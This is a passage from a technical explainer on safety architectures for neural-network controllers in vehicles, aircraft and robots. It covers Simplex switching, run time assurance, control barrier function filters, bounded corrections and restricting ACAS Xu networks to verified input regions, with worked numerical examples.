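*Forward simulation* of the backup takes much less computation than reachability analysis. The monitor predicts the state after the learned controller's next command, then simulates the backup from there to see whether it would reach safety. Each simulation covers only one possible future, however. If it assumes braking at 6 m/s² on a dry road, it will approve a plan that fails on a wet road at 4 m/s². Reachability analysis would cover both cases if the permitted range included 4 m/s². Forward simulation is therefore sound only when the model predicts the machine's motion exactly or the engineers have added a margin for the model's error.

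### Handing control back

In the original arrangement, the backup kept control permanently after a switch (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019, *Neural Simplex Architecture*). That makes sense if the switch reveals a bug in a new program, but if a network has given one bad command in an unusual situation, the machine needlessly loses the network's performance for the rest of its journey. Later designs therefore add *reverse switching*, which returns control to the learned controller once the danger has passed. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to be safe and stable before control returns.

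In the car example, control can switch back and forth between the two controllers. If the monitor switches at 42.5 m but the learned controller only holds the car's speed during the delay, braking starts with 3.2 m to spare. The switching rule requires a reserve beyond the pure braking distance, and this reserve shrinks as the car slows, from 9.2 m at 20 m/s to 3.2 m at about 6.7 m/s. At that speed, 6.9 m from the obstacle, the rule is satisfied again and the learned controller regains control. If it accelerates, the monitor takes control away at the next check, the backup brakes, and the cycle repeats. The car would creep towards the obstacle in a series of jerks without ever hitting it. Kobayashi and colleagues use the same condition, reversed, for returning to the learned controller as for leaving it, so their proof of safety doesn't rule this out.

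Rapid switching wears out machinery, and in some systems it is dangerous. Two controllers that are each stable alone can be unstable when they alternate, because each switch may leave the machine in a state that the next controller handles badly at first. The usual remedy is *hysteresis*, which makes the condition for returning to a controller stricter than the condition for leaving it. In the pendulum, the backup takes over when V reaches 1 and keeps control until V has fallen below 0.1. When the experimenters pushed the rod hard, the network drove it towards instability, the backup brought it nearly upright, and the network then resumed. The value 0.1 came from trial and error. A higher value would give the network more time in control but leave less margin before the next switch.

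Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex also retrains the network while the machine is running, after an unsafe proposal has triggered a switch to the backup, so that it should need the backup less often. They tried this on a ground rover among obstacles and on a controller for an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin. Retraining normally undermines earlier test results, but the safety argument here never relied on them, and a network that gets worse through retraining should only hand control to the backup more often. The argument about the network's performance does have to be made again after retraining.

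### A rover in a corridor

The pendulum is a convenient test, but it does not need a neural network. Nesti and colleagues' second machine, a small rover, is closer to a practical use. It drives along a 20-metre corridor with two turns, steered by a network that receives lidar distances straight ahead and 45 degrees to either side. No equation describes everything the rover may meet, so the team replaced the computed safe set with three zones around the vehicle. The conventional software caps the speed at 1.5 m/s when something enters the outer zone and at 1 m/s when something enters the middle zone. If something enters the inner zone, the software stops the rover, and a person must confirm before the network may drive again.

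The experimenters chose the zones by trial because the wheels slip on the smooth floor. They sent the rover toward a wall at close to its top speed of 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command came within one 100-millisecond cycle. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved through the corridor and the zones slowed it several times, but it reached the end without a safety stop.

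The side zones have a weaker justification than the front one. The team kept them small because larger zones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. They argue that small zones are acceptable because the network can't command more than 1 m/s. But the network runs in the compartment that the design treats as untrustworthy, and the simulated attack removed that limit. Enforcing the limit in the conventional software would be easy and would fix this weakness. The experiments were also individual runs, so they show that the mechanism works but not how often it fails.

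### When the backup itself is unverified

A verified backup can be as hard to build as the rest of the system. *Run time assurance* is the general term for designs that monitor and overrule a controller in operation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought, one that places the burden of verification on the backup, the monitor and the switch, and another that does not require the backup to be verified.

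Black-Box Simplex takes the second approach. In each cycle, the learned controller proposes one command. A planner, which may itself be a neural network, extends it into a plan that starts with that command and ends in a safe state. A verified decision module checks the plan by simulation or reachability analysis. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first command. If the plan fails or arrives late, the module discards it and carries out the next command of the stored plan.

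In the earlier example, the car is 45 m from the obstacle and each cycle lasts 0.3 s. The learned controller proposes accelerating, and the planner adds braking to a standstill. This plan needs 42.5 m, so it passes the check. One cycle later, the car is 38.9 m from the obstacle at 20.9 m/s, and the learned controller proposes accelerating again. Accelerating for another cycle and then braking would need 46 m, so the module rejects the proposal and carries out the rest of the stored plan, which stops the car 2.5 m short of the obstacle.

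Mehmood and colleagues prove that this is safe whatever the two controllers do. The system starts with a stored safe plan. In each cycle, the module either replaces it with another plan that has passed the check or continues the old one, whose remaining part is still safe. The module therefore always has a safe plan, and only the check has to be correct. A module that rejected everything would also satisfy this theorem, so they prove a second one. The learned controller keeps control throughout if it never gives a command that rules out recovery, the planner always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the module accepts every safe plan.

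Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighters that started on a large circle and all flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second. Neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, supplied the avoiding turns. ACAS Xu was designed mainly for pairs of aircraft. The decision module required aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart, and the first stored plan had every aircraft fly in clockwise circles.

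| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own, but they made the aircraft swing much wider than necessary. Black-Box Simplex let the aircraft stay closer to the direct route.

Computing time might be a problem in practice. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft. If one laptop simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it would run less than four times faster than real time, so it could simulate only about seven seconds of flight for each aircraft in the two seconds between decisions. Longer plans could not be simulated in time unless several processors shared the work. The aircraft would still be safe, since the module would fall back on the stored plan, but they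 would spend more time circling.

### Evidence from real aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best-established system in aviation that resembles Simplex, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. It has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014 and has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes its backup as a predefined manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. Auto GCAS is good evidence that a monitor can take over late and still recover the aircraft, but it is weaker evidence about neural networks, which may bring an aircraft into states that pilots rarely reach.

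Cofer, Amundson and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, applied the idea to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They built an architecture with several kinds of monitor, based on the aviation standard ASTM F3269, and reported that this architecture kept the aircraft safe when the network had defects. Taxiing is a favourable case because an aircraft on the ground can stop.

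DARPA, the US defence research agency, reported in 2024 that learned software had also flown a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A, over 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The fallback was the safety pilots on board, who could switch the software off but did not have to during the dogfights. Even if they had not needed to take over on any of the 21 flights, the 3/n rule would only show that the software needs a takeover on fewer than about one flight in seven, and the flights would not have tested how well a takeover works.

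### What the guarantee depends on

The first condition for the proofs to hold is that the model accurately describes the machine. If a wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² when the monitor assumes 6 m/s², switching to the backup controller at 42.5 m can end in a collision at 12 m/s. Engineers can design for wet roads, but the monitor must then either switch at 60.7 m in all weather or reliably detect rain. Mehmood and colleagues correctly reply that conventional control theory also relies on an accurate model, but this shows only that Simplex is no worse than the alternatives in this respect.

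Nesti and colleagues varied the parameters of their pendulum model by 5%, sampled the edge of the safe set, and found no state from which the backup failed, though they acknowledge that sampling gives no absolute guarantee. They also left out the prediction of the next state that a strict proof requires, because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was conservative enough that the omission never mattered in their experiments. Foo notes that engineers may have to find the recoverable region by experiment where no precise model exists, as is typical in chemical plants.

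The monitor also needs an accurate estimate of the state. If it overestimates the distance to an obstacle by 2 m, the car will hit the obstacle at up to 4.9 m/s. Kobayashi and colleagues propose a safety margin derived from the largest possible error, which works for a sensor with known accuracy. No margin helps if the monitor misses the obstacle altogether. Perception Simplex addresses that problem by giving the car a separate geometric obstacle detector. For similar reasons, the rover's monitor uses only lidar, not the camera. But the network gets its distances from the same lidar, so a fault in that sensor would give both wrong data.

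This difficulty grows as the learned component takes on more complex tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data. These models would help to build an explicit description of the objects in a scene and their relations, which conventional software can check. The proposal is a research agenda with no results yet. The paper acknowledges that perception errors will carry over into the description, and even a verified monitor will reach wrong conclusions if the description it reads is wrong.

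Timing is easier to control. A late command from the network does no harm if the monitor responds by switching to the backup, as in the pendulum. But the verified parts must never be late. Sha makes this a condition of the architecture, along with protecting the simple parts from faults in the complex ones. Measurements alone can't establish that the verified parts will always be on time. In 10,000 samples, the pendulum's longest round trip to the network and back took 3.976 milliseconds of a 4-millisecond cycle. At one sample per cycle, those samples cover 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run might well exceed the limit. The rover's conventional software met its 100-millisecond deadline in 3,000 samples, but it runs on a reduced version of Linux, which does not guarantee response times.

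*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) points out that giving each component its own Simplex system is inadequate, because components interact. Two aircraft, for example, might each make a verified escape turn and turn into each other. The paper proposes contracts in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as the others meet their own guarantees. The monitors enforce these contracts.

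Finally, the backup controller needs a safe state to bring the system to. For a drone, Mehmood and colleagues suggest landing at the nearest emergency site. Their F-16s circle instead, which is permanently safe only in a model that ignores fuel. They describe circling as a way to allow time for human intervention, so the real fallback is a person, who must find a solution before the fuel runs out.

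## Checking and correcting each proposed action

A Simplex monitor decides which of two controllers runs the machine. A conventional channel can also check each output of the learned component. It may accept a proposed command or plan, change it as little as possible, or replace it with its own. This channel can be much simpler than a component that performs the task, because some solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

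### Proposals that are easy to check

A lorry can visit 20 stops in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different orders, but a short program can check any one route by confirming, leg by leg, that every bridge is high enough and that the driver gets the required breaks. Finding a railway timetable for hundreds of trains is also hard, but a program can quickly confirm that no two trains occupy the same section of track at the same time. If a learned component proposes the timetable, the program can check it without anyone having to understand how the component found it.

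The check covers only the requirements that engineers have written down, so Zheng and colleagues recommend independent checks wherever engineers can formally specify a correct output. For example, a timetable that passes a check for conflicts may still make passengers miss every connection, and there is usually no quick way to confirm that a timetable is the best possible one.

The procedure has four steps:

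1. The learned component proposes a solution before a fixed cutoff time.
2. An acceptance check tests the solution against every safety requirement.
3. If the solution passes, the system uses it.
4. If it fails or arrives late, a conventional method computes a solution before the deadline.

Step 4 determines how fast the computer must be. Suppose each cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, the network is allowed 10, the check takes 5, and the conventional solver usually needs 20 but sometimes 90. If the check accepts 99% of proposals, the average cycle needs about 15 milliseconds of computing. But if the check rejects a proposal and the solver is slow, the cycle needs 105 milliseconds, and the machine gets no command in time. At ten cycles a second, a rejection rate of 1% means 360 rejections an hour, probably in unusual situations where the solver may also be slow. The learned component therefore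 shortens the average computing time but lengthens the worst case. Engineers can avoid the added delay by running the solver in parallel from the start of every cycle, but then the network saves no computing.

The backup controller may have to share the processor with other software. To keep the fallback within a processor budget, Adhikary and Dey design several backup controllers that run at different rates and can safely follow one another.

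A learned component can also suggest a starting point for an optimiser, a program that improves a solution step by step. The optimiser still produces the answer, so a bad suggestion only slows it down. That delay may matter, though, and Hose, Köhler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Approximate non-linear model predictive control with safety-augmented neural networks* that the worst-case computation time can remain long. They cite work in which learned starting points doubled the speed for linear systems, and other work in which the average time went up.

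Even frequent failures can be acceptable when there is no deadline. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which learned models propose settings for aerodynamic simulations. A rules engine rejects settings that break explicit limits, and a validated physics solver makes the final decision. The company that builds the system reports that, on unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74% over 100 cases. The other 26% only wasted computing time, but an aircraft in flight can't wait for another attempt.

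### Keeping a valid plan in reserve

*Model predictive control* is a conventional method with this timing problem. In each cycle, the controller plans a sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new state. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (Clement, Farsang and colleagues, 2026) reports that planning for a simulated robot arm took 35 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 270 milliseconds. A solver whose planning time varies this much is a poor fallback when the deadline is short.

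Hose and colleagues use a stored plan instead of the solver, as Black-Box Simplex does. In their version, the network proposes the whole sequence of commands, which must end in a region where a simple controller can keep the machine safe. After each cycle, the system adds a command from that controller to the end of the plan, so the plan never runs out. In Clement and colleagues' tests, falling back on the stored plan took about 0.1 milliseconds.

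A system that only checks for safety could keep accepting safe plans that never bring the machine to its target. Hose and colleagues therefore also compare costs. The cost V of a plan adds up the machine's distance from its target and the control effort over the horizon, and the system accepts a new plan only if its V is no higher than the stored plan's. V then falls in every cycle by at least the cost ℓ of the step just taken. Since V can't fall below zero, the step costs must shrink towards zero, so the machine approaches its target.

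This strict test rejects many plans that are only slightly worse than the stored one. Clement and colleagues found that the test accepted only 4.4% of proposals for the robot arm. They therefore allowed a new plan's cost to exceed the stored plan's by up to 0.9ℓ, with a fixed cap on the excess, and acceptance rose to 97.1%. V still falls by at least 0.1ℓ per cycle, so the machine continues to approach its target.

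In tests on four simulated machines, the networks broke a constraint in 0.6% to 7.0% of runs without the check and in none with it. Decisions with the check took less than half a millisecond. But the network was not always useful. The table shows how much the cost exceeded the full solver's, first when the solver had supplied a good initial plan and then when the initial plan was safe but poor.

| Machine | Good first plan, no network | Good first plan, with network | Poor first plan, no network | Poor first plan, with network |
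|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 1.59% | 0.10% | 11.2% | 0.85% |
| Chain of masses | 0.05% | 0.02% | 70.6% | 0.88% |
| Vehicle | 0.04% | 0.02% | 18.0% | 0.10% |
| Robot arm | 0.00% | 0.26% | 71.3% | 5.3% |

The network was valuable when the first plan was poor, but it barely helped after a good one and made the robot arm perform slightly worse. However, the simulated machines behaved exactly as the model predicted, which favours replaying an old plan. On a real machine, wind or friction would gradually make the stored plan less suitable, and the proof of safety would no longer apply without changes.

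Testing needs to establish much less in this arrangement, because the safety argument depends on the check. Clement and colleagues ran each network 3,000 times to estimate how often the check accepts its proposals. With 95% confidence, the true average acceptance rate is at most √(ln 40 / 6,000), or about 2.5 percentage points, below the measured one. That is precise enough for a claim about performance, though it could not show that a catastrophic failure is rare.

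### Changing a command as little as possible

A refusal discards the whole proposal even if it was only slightly unsafe. A *safety filter* replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, a number h calculated from the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the usual condition in a form equivalent to

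dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. The safety margin h may shrink, but the permitted rate falls as the margin gets smaller. From a starting value h₀, the margin after t seconds is at least h₀e^(−γt), which never reaches zero.

For a car at speed v and distance d from a fixed obstacle, the stopping distance derived earlier gives

h = d − v²/2b,

the distance that would be left over after braking at the full rate b. If the car accelerates at a, then d changes at the rate −v and v at the rate a, so

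dh/dt = −v − va/b.

Inserting this into the condition and solving for a gives

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1).

With the obstacle 50 m away, a speed of 20 m/s and brakes that deliver 6 m/s², h is 16.7 m. For γ = 1 per second, the acceleration can be at most −1.0 m/s², so the car must brake gently. For γ = 2 per second, the limit is +4.0 m/s², so the car may speed up. If the learned controller proposes holding the speed, the filter with γ = 1 changes the command to gentle braking, while the filter with γ = 2 does not change it.

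The constant γ controls how quickly the car may use up its margin. At 20 m/s, the filter starts to slow the car 53.3 m from the obstacle with γ = 1 and 43.3 m from it with γ = 2. Both settings require full braking when h reaches zero. A low γ therefore gives early, gentle interventions, many of them unnecessary, while a high γ gives late, abrupt ones. With a very high γ, the filter does almost nothing until the car reaches the edge of the safe set and then brakes fully, much like a Simplex switch.

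When a command has several parts, the filter finds the safe command u that minimises ‖u − u_L‖², the squared distance from the learned command u_L. For example, a robot 1 m from a wall, with h equal to that distance and γ = 1, may approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s. If the learned command is 3 m/s towards the wall and 2 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 1 m/s and leaves the second unchanged. With a single condition like this, a short formula gives the answer without an optimiser.

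The engineers must still account for the actuators' limits. The +4.0 m/s² is only an upper limit on acceleration, so an engine that can deliver only 3 m/s² stays within it. The limit on braking matters more. In the car example, the filter never requires more than 6 m/s² of braking inside the safe set, because h already includes that limit. If h were the distance alone (h = d), the condition with γ = 1 would allow any speed up to 50 m/s at 50 m, although the car needs 208 m to stop from 50 m/s. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that barrier functions don't in general guarantee commands within the actuators' limits.

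The condition also assumes that the filter can adjust the command continuously, whereas a computer holds each command for a whole cycle. If the car accelerates at 4.0 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, h falls to 6.4 m, although the continuous formula gives a lower bound of 9.1 m. Yang and colleagues prove that this error shrinks faster than the cycle length, and their analysis requires γ times the cycle length to be at most 1. They consider cycles of up to 0.01 seconds short enough for typical simulations.

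### Shields and learned filters

For a machine with a limited number of states, engineers can work out the safe actions in advance and block all others. Researchers usually call this a *shield*. If a warehouse robot uses one unit of charge per square and is six squares from its charger with six units left, the shield allows only moves that bring it closer. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes shields from filters that work directly on continuous quantities such as speed. To build a shield for a car, engineers have to divide positions and speeds into cells and allow an action only if it is safe from every state in the car's current cell. Smaller cells block fewer safe actions but make the table of allowed actions much larger.

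Oh and colleagues also compared two filters for a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. Both could fall back on the same learned avoidance manoeuvre. One filter used a network to estimate whether a state was safe, and the other used forward simulation to check that the car could still stop after the proposed action. Over five training runs on each of two tasks, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The other filter allowed some, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter.

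The comparison shows why a filter between a network and a motor isn't necessarily a conventional channel. *FAITH* (2026) and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also train the filter, which may be the only practical choice for complicated robots. Their filters may prevent many accidents, but engineers would have to assure a second learned component.

### Adding a bounded correction

With a safety filter, the learned component supplies the command and the conventional channel corrects it. *Bounded correction* reverses these roles. A conventional controller calculates the command u_C, and the learned component may add an adjustment u_L, which conventional software clips to a fixed range:

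u = u_C + clip(u_L, −ε, +ε).

The learned component might propose an adjustment to compensate for worn tyres or a heavy load. If the limit ε is 2, a proposed adjustment of 10 is reduced to 2. In the safety argument, engineers treat the adjustment as one more disturbance, like a gust of wind.

The value of ε follows from how much disturbance the conventional controller tolerates. Take a lane-keeping controller that removes 20% of the car's sideways offset in each cycle, while wind and the slope of the road can push the car up to 4 cm per cycle. If the learned adjustment can move it by a further ε cm, the largest offset e that can persist satisfies

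e = 0.8e + 4 + ε, or e = 5(4 + ε).

If the car must stay within 50 cm of the centre of the lane, ε can be at most 6 cm. A car that starts within those 50 cm stays there even if the network pushes it to the same side in every cycle. But the network raises the worst offset from 20 cm to 50 cm, which uses up all the margin the controller had left. The limit also prevents the network from swerving around an obstacle, even one it has clearly recognised.

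The conventional command must leave room for the adjustment. Hose and colleagues handle this with a robust version of their controller, which keeps its commands ε short of the actuators' limits. It also keeps the predicted states away from their limits, by a distance that grows along the plan. If each step can multiply an existing deviation by L, the distance after k steps is proportional to

1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1).

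With L = 1.2, the sum reaches 26 after ten steps, while with L = 0.8 it never exceeds 5. A controller that quickly removes deviations can therefore tolerate a much larger adjustment. Any plan that stays within ε of the robust plan at every step provably meets the original constraints.

Their quadcopter experiment shows why the clip is necessary. They trained a network to imitate the robust controller but didn't clip its output. The margin was 0.005, less than 1% of the largest tilt command. On test states that weren't in the training data, only 72% of the network's plans met the constraints. By their theorem, the network must have exceeded the margin in the other 28%. When the simulated quadcopter always followed the network, it stayed within its limits in 84.8% of runs. With the acceptance check and the stored plan, it did so in every run and used the stored plan in only about 8% of steps.

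Clipping the network's output would have kept it within the margin, but would have required computing the conventional plan in every cycle. The solver that computes this plan took more than 1.5 seconds for the quadcopter, which needs a new command every 0.1 seconds. Bounded correction therefore suits machines whose conventional controller is fast and reasonably good. Where that controller is too slow, engineers have to check the network's plan instead.

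### Whether the learned controller comes to depend on the filter

Many learned controllers come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers call the resulting controller a *policy*. They often leave the safety filter on during training, which prevents crashes. But a policy that never experiences a crash may not learn to avoid one, and may come to rely on the filter to correct it.

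Yang and colleagues found this in a simulation where a simple robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. Some policies trained with the filter, and some received a penalty for proposing commands that the filter would have changed. The table gives the share of more than 1,000 random test courses that the robot completed.

| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without the filter |
|---|---|---|
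| No safety measures | Not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than the policy trained with no safety measures. Adding the penalty during training removed most of this dependence on the filter. Yang and colleagues then ran a humanoid robot without a filter, since noisy sensors and limited computing power make one hard to use on the robot. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed steps 30 cm high. But in the simulation, removing the filter raised the failure rate from 1.0% to 7.3%, even for the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty. In a safety-critical system, removing the filter would also leave the conventional channel with no authority over decisions.

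Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues obtained similar results with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight, where the highest possible score was 250. A policy trained with the filter and a mild penalty scored 214.1 with the filter and 31.2 without it. A policy trained with a penalty ten times as heavy scored 210.7 both with and without the filter. However, every policy they tested broke constraints once the filter was off, so the filter was still needed for safety.

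Training without the filter causes the opposite problem, because the policy isn't prepared for the corrections. The drone policy trained this way scored 222.1 with the filter off and 200.2 with it on. Such a policy may keep proposing actions that break a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections then make the motion jerky. On a real drone with the filter on, a policy trained without the filter or any penalty scored 263.5 out of 375, and the best policy trained with the filter scored 316.1. A policy trained without the filter but with a simple penalty for breaking constraints scored 311.7, so including the filter in training added little.

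The guarantee on the real drone was also weaker than in theory. The experimenters had to soften the constraints to keep the filter working. They also measured model errors of up to 0.1267, but treated the largest values as outliers and assumed a maximum of 0.0515.

Oh and colleagues prove that a policy need not lose any performance if it trains and operates with the same perfect filter. A perfect filter changes only commands that would take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. It leaves safe policies unchanged and makes unsafe ones safe, so the best policy under the filter performs as well as the best safe policy. The barrier filter with γ = 1 isn't perfect, because it makes the car brake at 50 m when the car could brake later and still stop in time. The theorem applies to the result that training approaches in the long run and doesn't cover a later change of filter, so engineers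 who adjust γ after training should measure the performance again.

As long as the filter works and stays on, a policy that depends on it is no less safe than one that doesn't. Depending on it becomes dangerous if the filter fails, or if someone takes an accident-free record as evidence that the policy could work alone. To judge the policy itself, engineers have to log its original proposals and how often the filter changed them. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the safety layer intervened on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved like an ordinary linear controller. Anyone who checked only whether the pendulum stayed up would have credited the policy with corrections made by the safety layer.

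## Restricting the inputs on which the learned component is used

Besides using a conventional channel to check a learned component's outputs, engineers can restrict the component in advance to inputs for which they have shown it to be adequate. A conventional function handles all other inputs. A simple verified function can route each input to one or the other before the learned component runs. For a collision-avoidance system with a few numerical inputs, engineers can establish almost completely where the component is adequate, but for camera images they have to rely on much weaker evidence.

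### Replacing the tables of a collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu, the system for unmanned aircraft mentioned earlier, issues an advisory once a second: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The choice depends on seven inputs, which are the distance, direction and relative heading of the other aircraft, the two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The designers calculated scores for the advisories in advance over a grid of these inputs and stored the scores in lookup tables.

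The tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, while the latest versions of one flight management computer have 512 MB. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes replacing the tables with 45 neural networks that approximate them in about 3 MB. But the networks sometimes give different advice from the tables. *Reluplex* (2017) points out that even 1.5 million simulated encounters can't rule out faulty advice, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) found that aircraft following the networks alone could collide.

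Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, kept the networks but restricted where they may act:

1. Engineers divide the range of possible inputs into boxes whose corners are grid points of the tables.
2. For each box b, they determine T(b), the set of advisories that the tables give there, and N(b), the set of advisories that the network could give anywhere inside.
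3. If N(b) ⊆ T(b), the network may handle the box. If not, or if the proof fails, they keep the original table entries for it.
4. In flight, a check module finds the box that contains the current input. It uses the table entries if the box has any, and the network otherwise.

In 87% of the boxes, the tables give only one advisory, so the network has to match it. At any point in a box on the border between "clear of conflict" and "weak left", the network may give either advisory, so it may begin a turn slightly earlier or later than the tables would.

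Step 2 needs formal verification because each box contains infinitely many inputs. Damour and colleagues first used DeepPoly, which calculates outer limits on the network's outputs over a whole box. For example, if the score for "strong left" always lies between 2 and 3 and every other score stays below 1, "strong left" has the highest score everywhere in the box. If the calculated ranges overlap, the answer is unknown, because they may be wider than the network's actual ranges. Damour and colleagues then ran exact solvers, including the one that *Reluplex* introduced, on the undecided boxes. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each network design, and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours.

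Damour and colleagues could do even this for only part of the problem. They fixed both speeds and considered only aircraft that had already lost vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. The full range of inputs has about 36.8 billion boxes, or 121,000 times as many. At the same rate, the exact solvers would need more than 600 years, though many computers could share the work. Damour and colleagues justify the fixed speeds as the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof for all speeds.

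### How much of the tables remains

The two selected network designs agreed with the tables on 95.4% and 95.8% of the data. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* gives their sizes as about 122 MB and 218 MB, with 162 kB and 39 kB of retained table entries, but the text of the 2021 paper gives about 4 kB for the retained boxes of each design. At the paper's 24 bytes per box, the retained boxes make up between about 0.05% and 2% of the 304,000 boxes, depending on which figure is used. The discrepancy hardly affects the total size, because the networks use nearly all the memory.

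The network sizes are harder to explain. One design has six hidden layers of 50 units, or about 13,300 weights and biases. Forty-five such networks would need 2.4 MB at four bytes per number, close to the 3 MB reported for the earlier set. The 122 MB figure may therefore be due more to the storage format than to the networks themselves.

The later study, from the German Aerospace Center, avoids formal verification. The researchers used simplified horizontal and vertical versions of the system and ran the networks on every grid point. Wherever a network gave the wrong advisory, they stored the right one as an exception. They had trained the networks on the same points, since overfitting does no harm when the system never uses any other input.

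| Version | Grid points | Network correct | Size of networks | Size of exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 2.15 million | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| Vertical | 36.5 million | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

With a less accurate network, this method needs more memory but still gives correct answers, because the list of exceptions corrects every error. The developers could therefore choose the network's shape purely to save space. Looking up an answer took less than 0.1 milliseconds on a desktop computer, well within the one-second cycle.

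The guarantee covers only the grid points, and the system rounds every real input to the nearest one. In the horizontal version, neighbouring grid points are 9 degrees apart in direction and, at long range, up to 8,000 feet apart in distance. An aircraft 43,900 feet away gets the advice for 40,000 feet. The original tables interpolate between grid points, so the two systems can give different advice between points even though they agree at every grid point. The boxes from 2021 cover the space between the points but require far more computation.

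The memory saving is also less impressive than it looks, because the 4 GiB are for the full system and the simplified versions leave out much of it. A plain list of the advisory for every grid point, in a fixed order and at one byte each, would take 2.1 MiB for the horizontal version and 34.8 MiB for the vertical one, less than the networks and exceptions together. The developers expect a more compact format to reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, but the plain list would also shrink, to about 17 MiB, because half a byte is enough to distinguish nine advisories. The experiment demonstrates that the method gives correct answers on the grid, but not that it takes less memory than a well-packed table. Networks may still save memory at full scale, where each horizontal part would have about 1.2 billion grid points instead of 53,792.

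### Why the method does not carry over to images

In the 2022 talk *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, Pagetti, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the right answer is known for every input. The tables are part of the system's standard, so agreeing with them counts as meeting the requirements. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out a certification argument for the same system, but the argument is based on a draft standard that could still change.

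The small number of inputs matters just as much. *Verifying Low dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* proposes rounding the inputs before they reach the ACAS Xu networks, so that engineers can verify the networks by checking the output for every possible input. Other functions share both advantages. *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* (Ducoffe, 2022) describes how Airbus would like to use neural networks in place of validated physics models that are too heavy for on-board computers. Engineers can run the physics model on the ground as often as they like to find where the network underestimates the braking distance, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

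Engineers have no table that gives the right answer for every camera image, and if they had one, they wouldn't need the network. There are also too many possible images to list, as the earlier example of a tiny greyscale image showed. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network's answer stays the same when every pixel changes slightly, but not that the original answer was right. The proof also covers only images close to the original, and the next image from a moving camera will usually differ by much more than that.

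Functions with a complete reference are therefore the easiest to protect, but the network only saves memory or time on them, as it does for the cruising-altitude function. For a task such as recognising a runway, where the network provides a new ability, engineers need other ways to decide on which inputs to trust it.

### Monitoring the conditions of use

One way to restrict the inputs is to use an *operational-design-domain monitor*, which compares the conditions measured when the camera took the picture with the limits for which engineers developed and tested the component. It might check position, speed, time of day, rainfall and camera exposure. The monitor can be entirely conventional, with a rule for each condition.

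Engineers usually start with limits on the whole vehicle and have to translate them into properties of the network's input. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) makes this translation the first phase of its development process. As an invented example, suppose a camera shows an object of width W at distance d as 2,000 × W/d pixels across. A boat 8 metres long then appears 16 pixels across at 1 km and 8 pixels across at 2 km. If the training data contain no boats smaller than 16 pixels, the monitor should allow detection only within 1 km, or the engineers should collect more data.

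Pagetti's group also studied a camera that reads French railway signals. The pictures came from a train that ran twice a month on particular lines south-east of Paris. The signals vary a great deal, and one type of panel can show up to 18 states. A position check could very reliably confine the component to the lines where the train had collected data, but it would not detect a branch that had grown in front of a signal, or a new kind of lamp.

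A conventional monitor of this type can therefore firmly support the claim that the component acts only under the listed conditions. It doesn't show that the component works under those conditions, because engineers can list hazards such as rain and darkness but not everything that might appear in front of a camera on a dry afternoon.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

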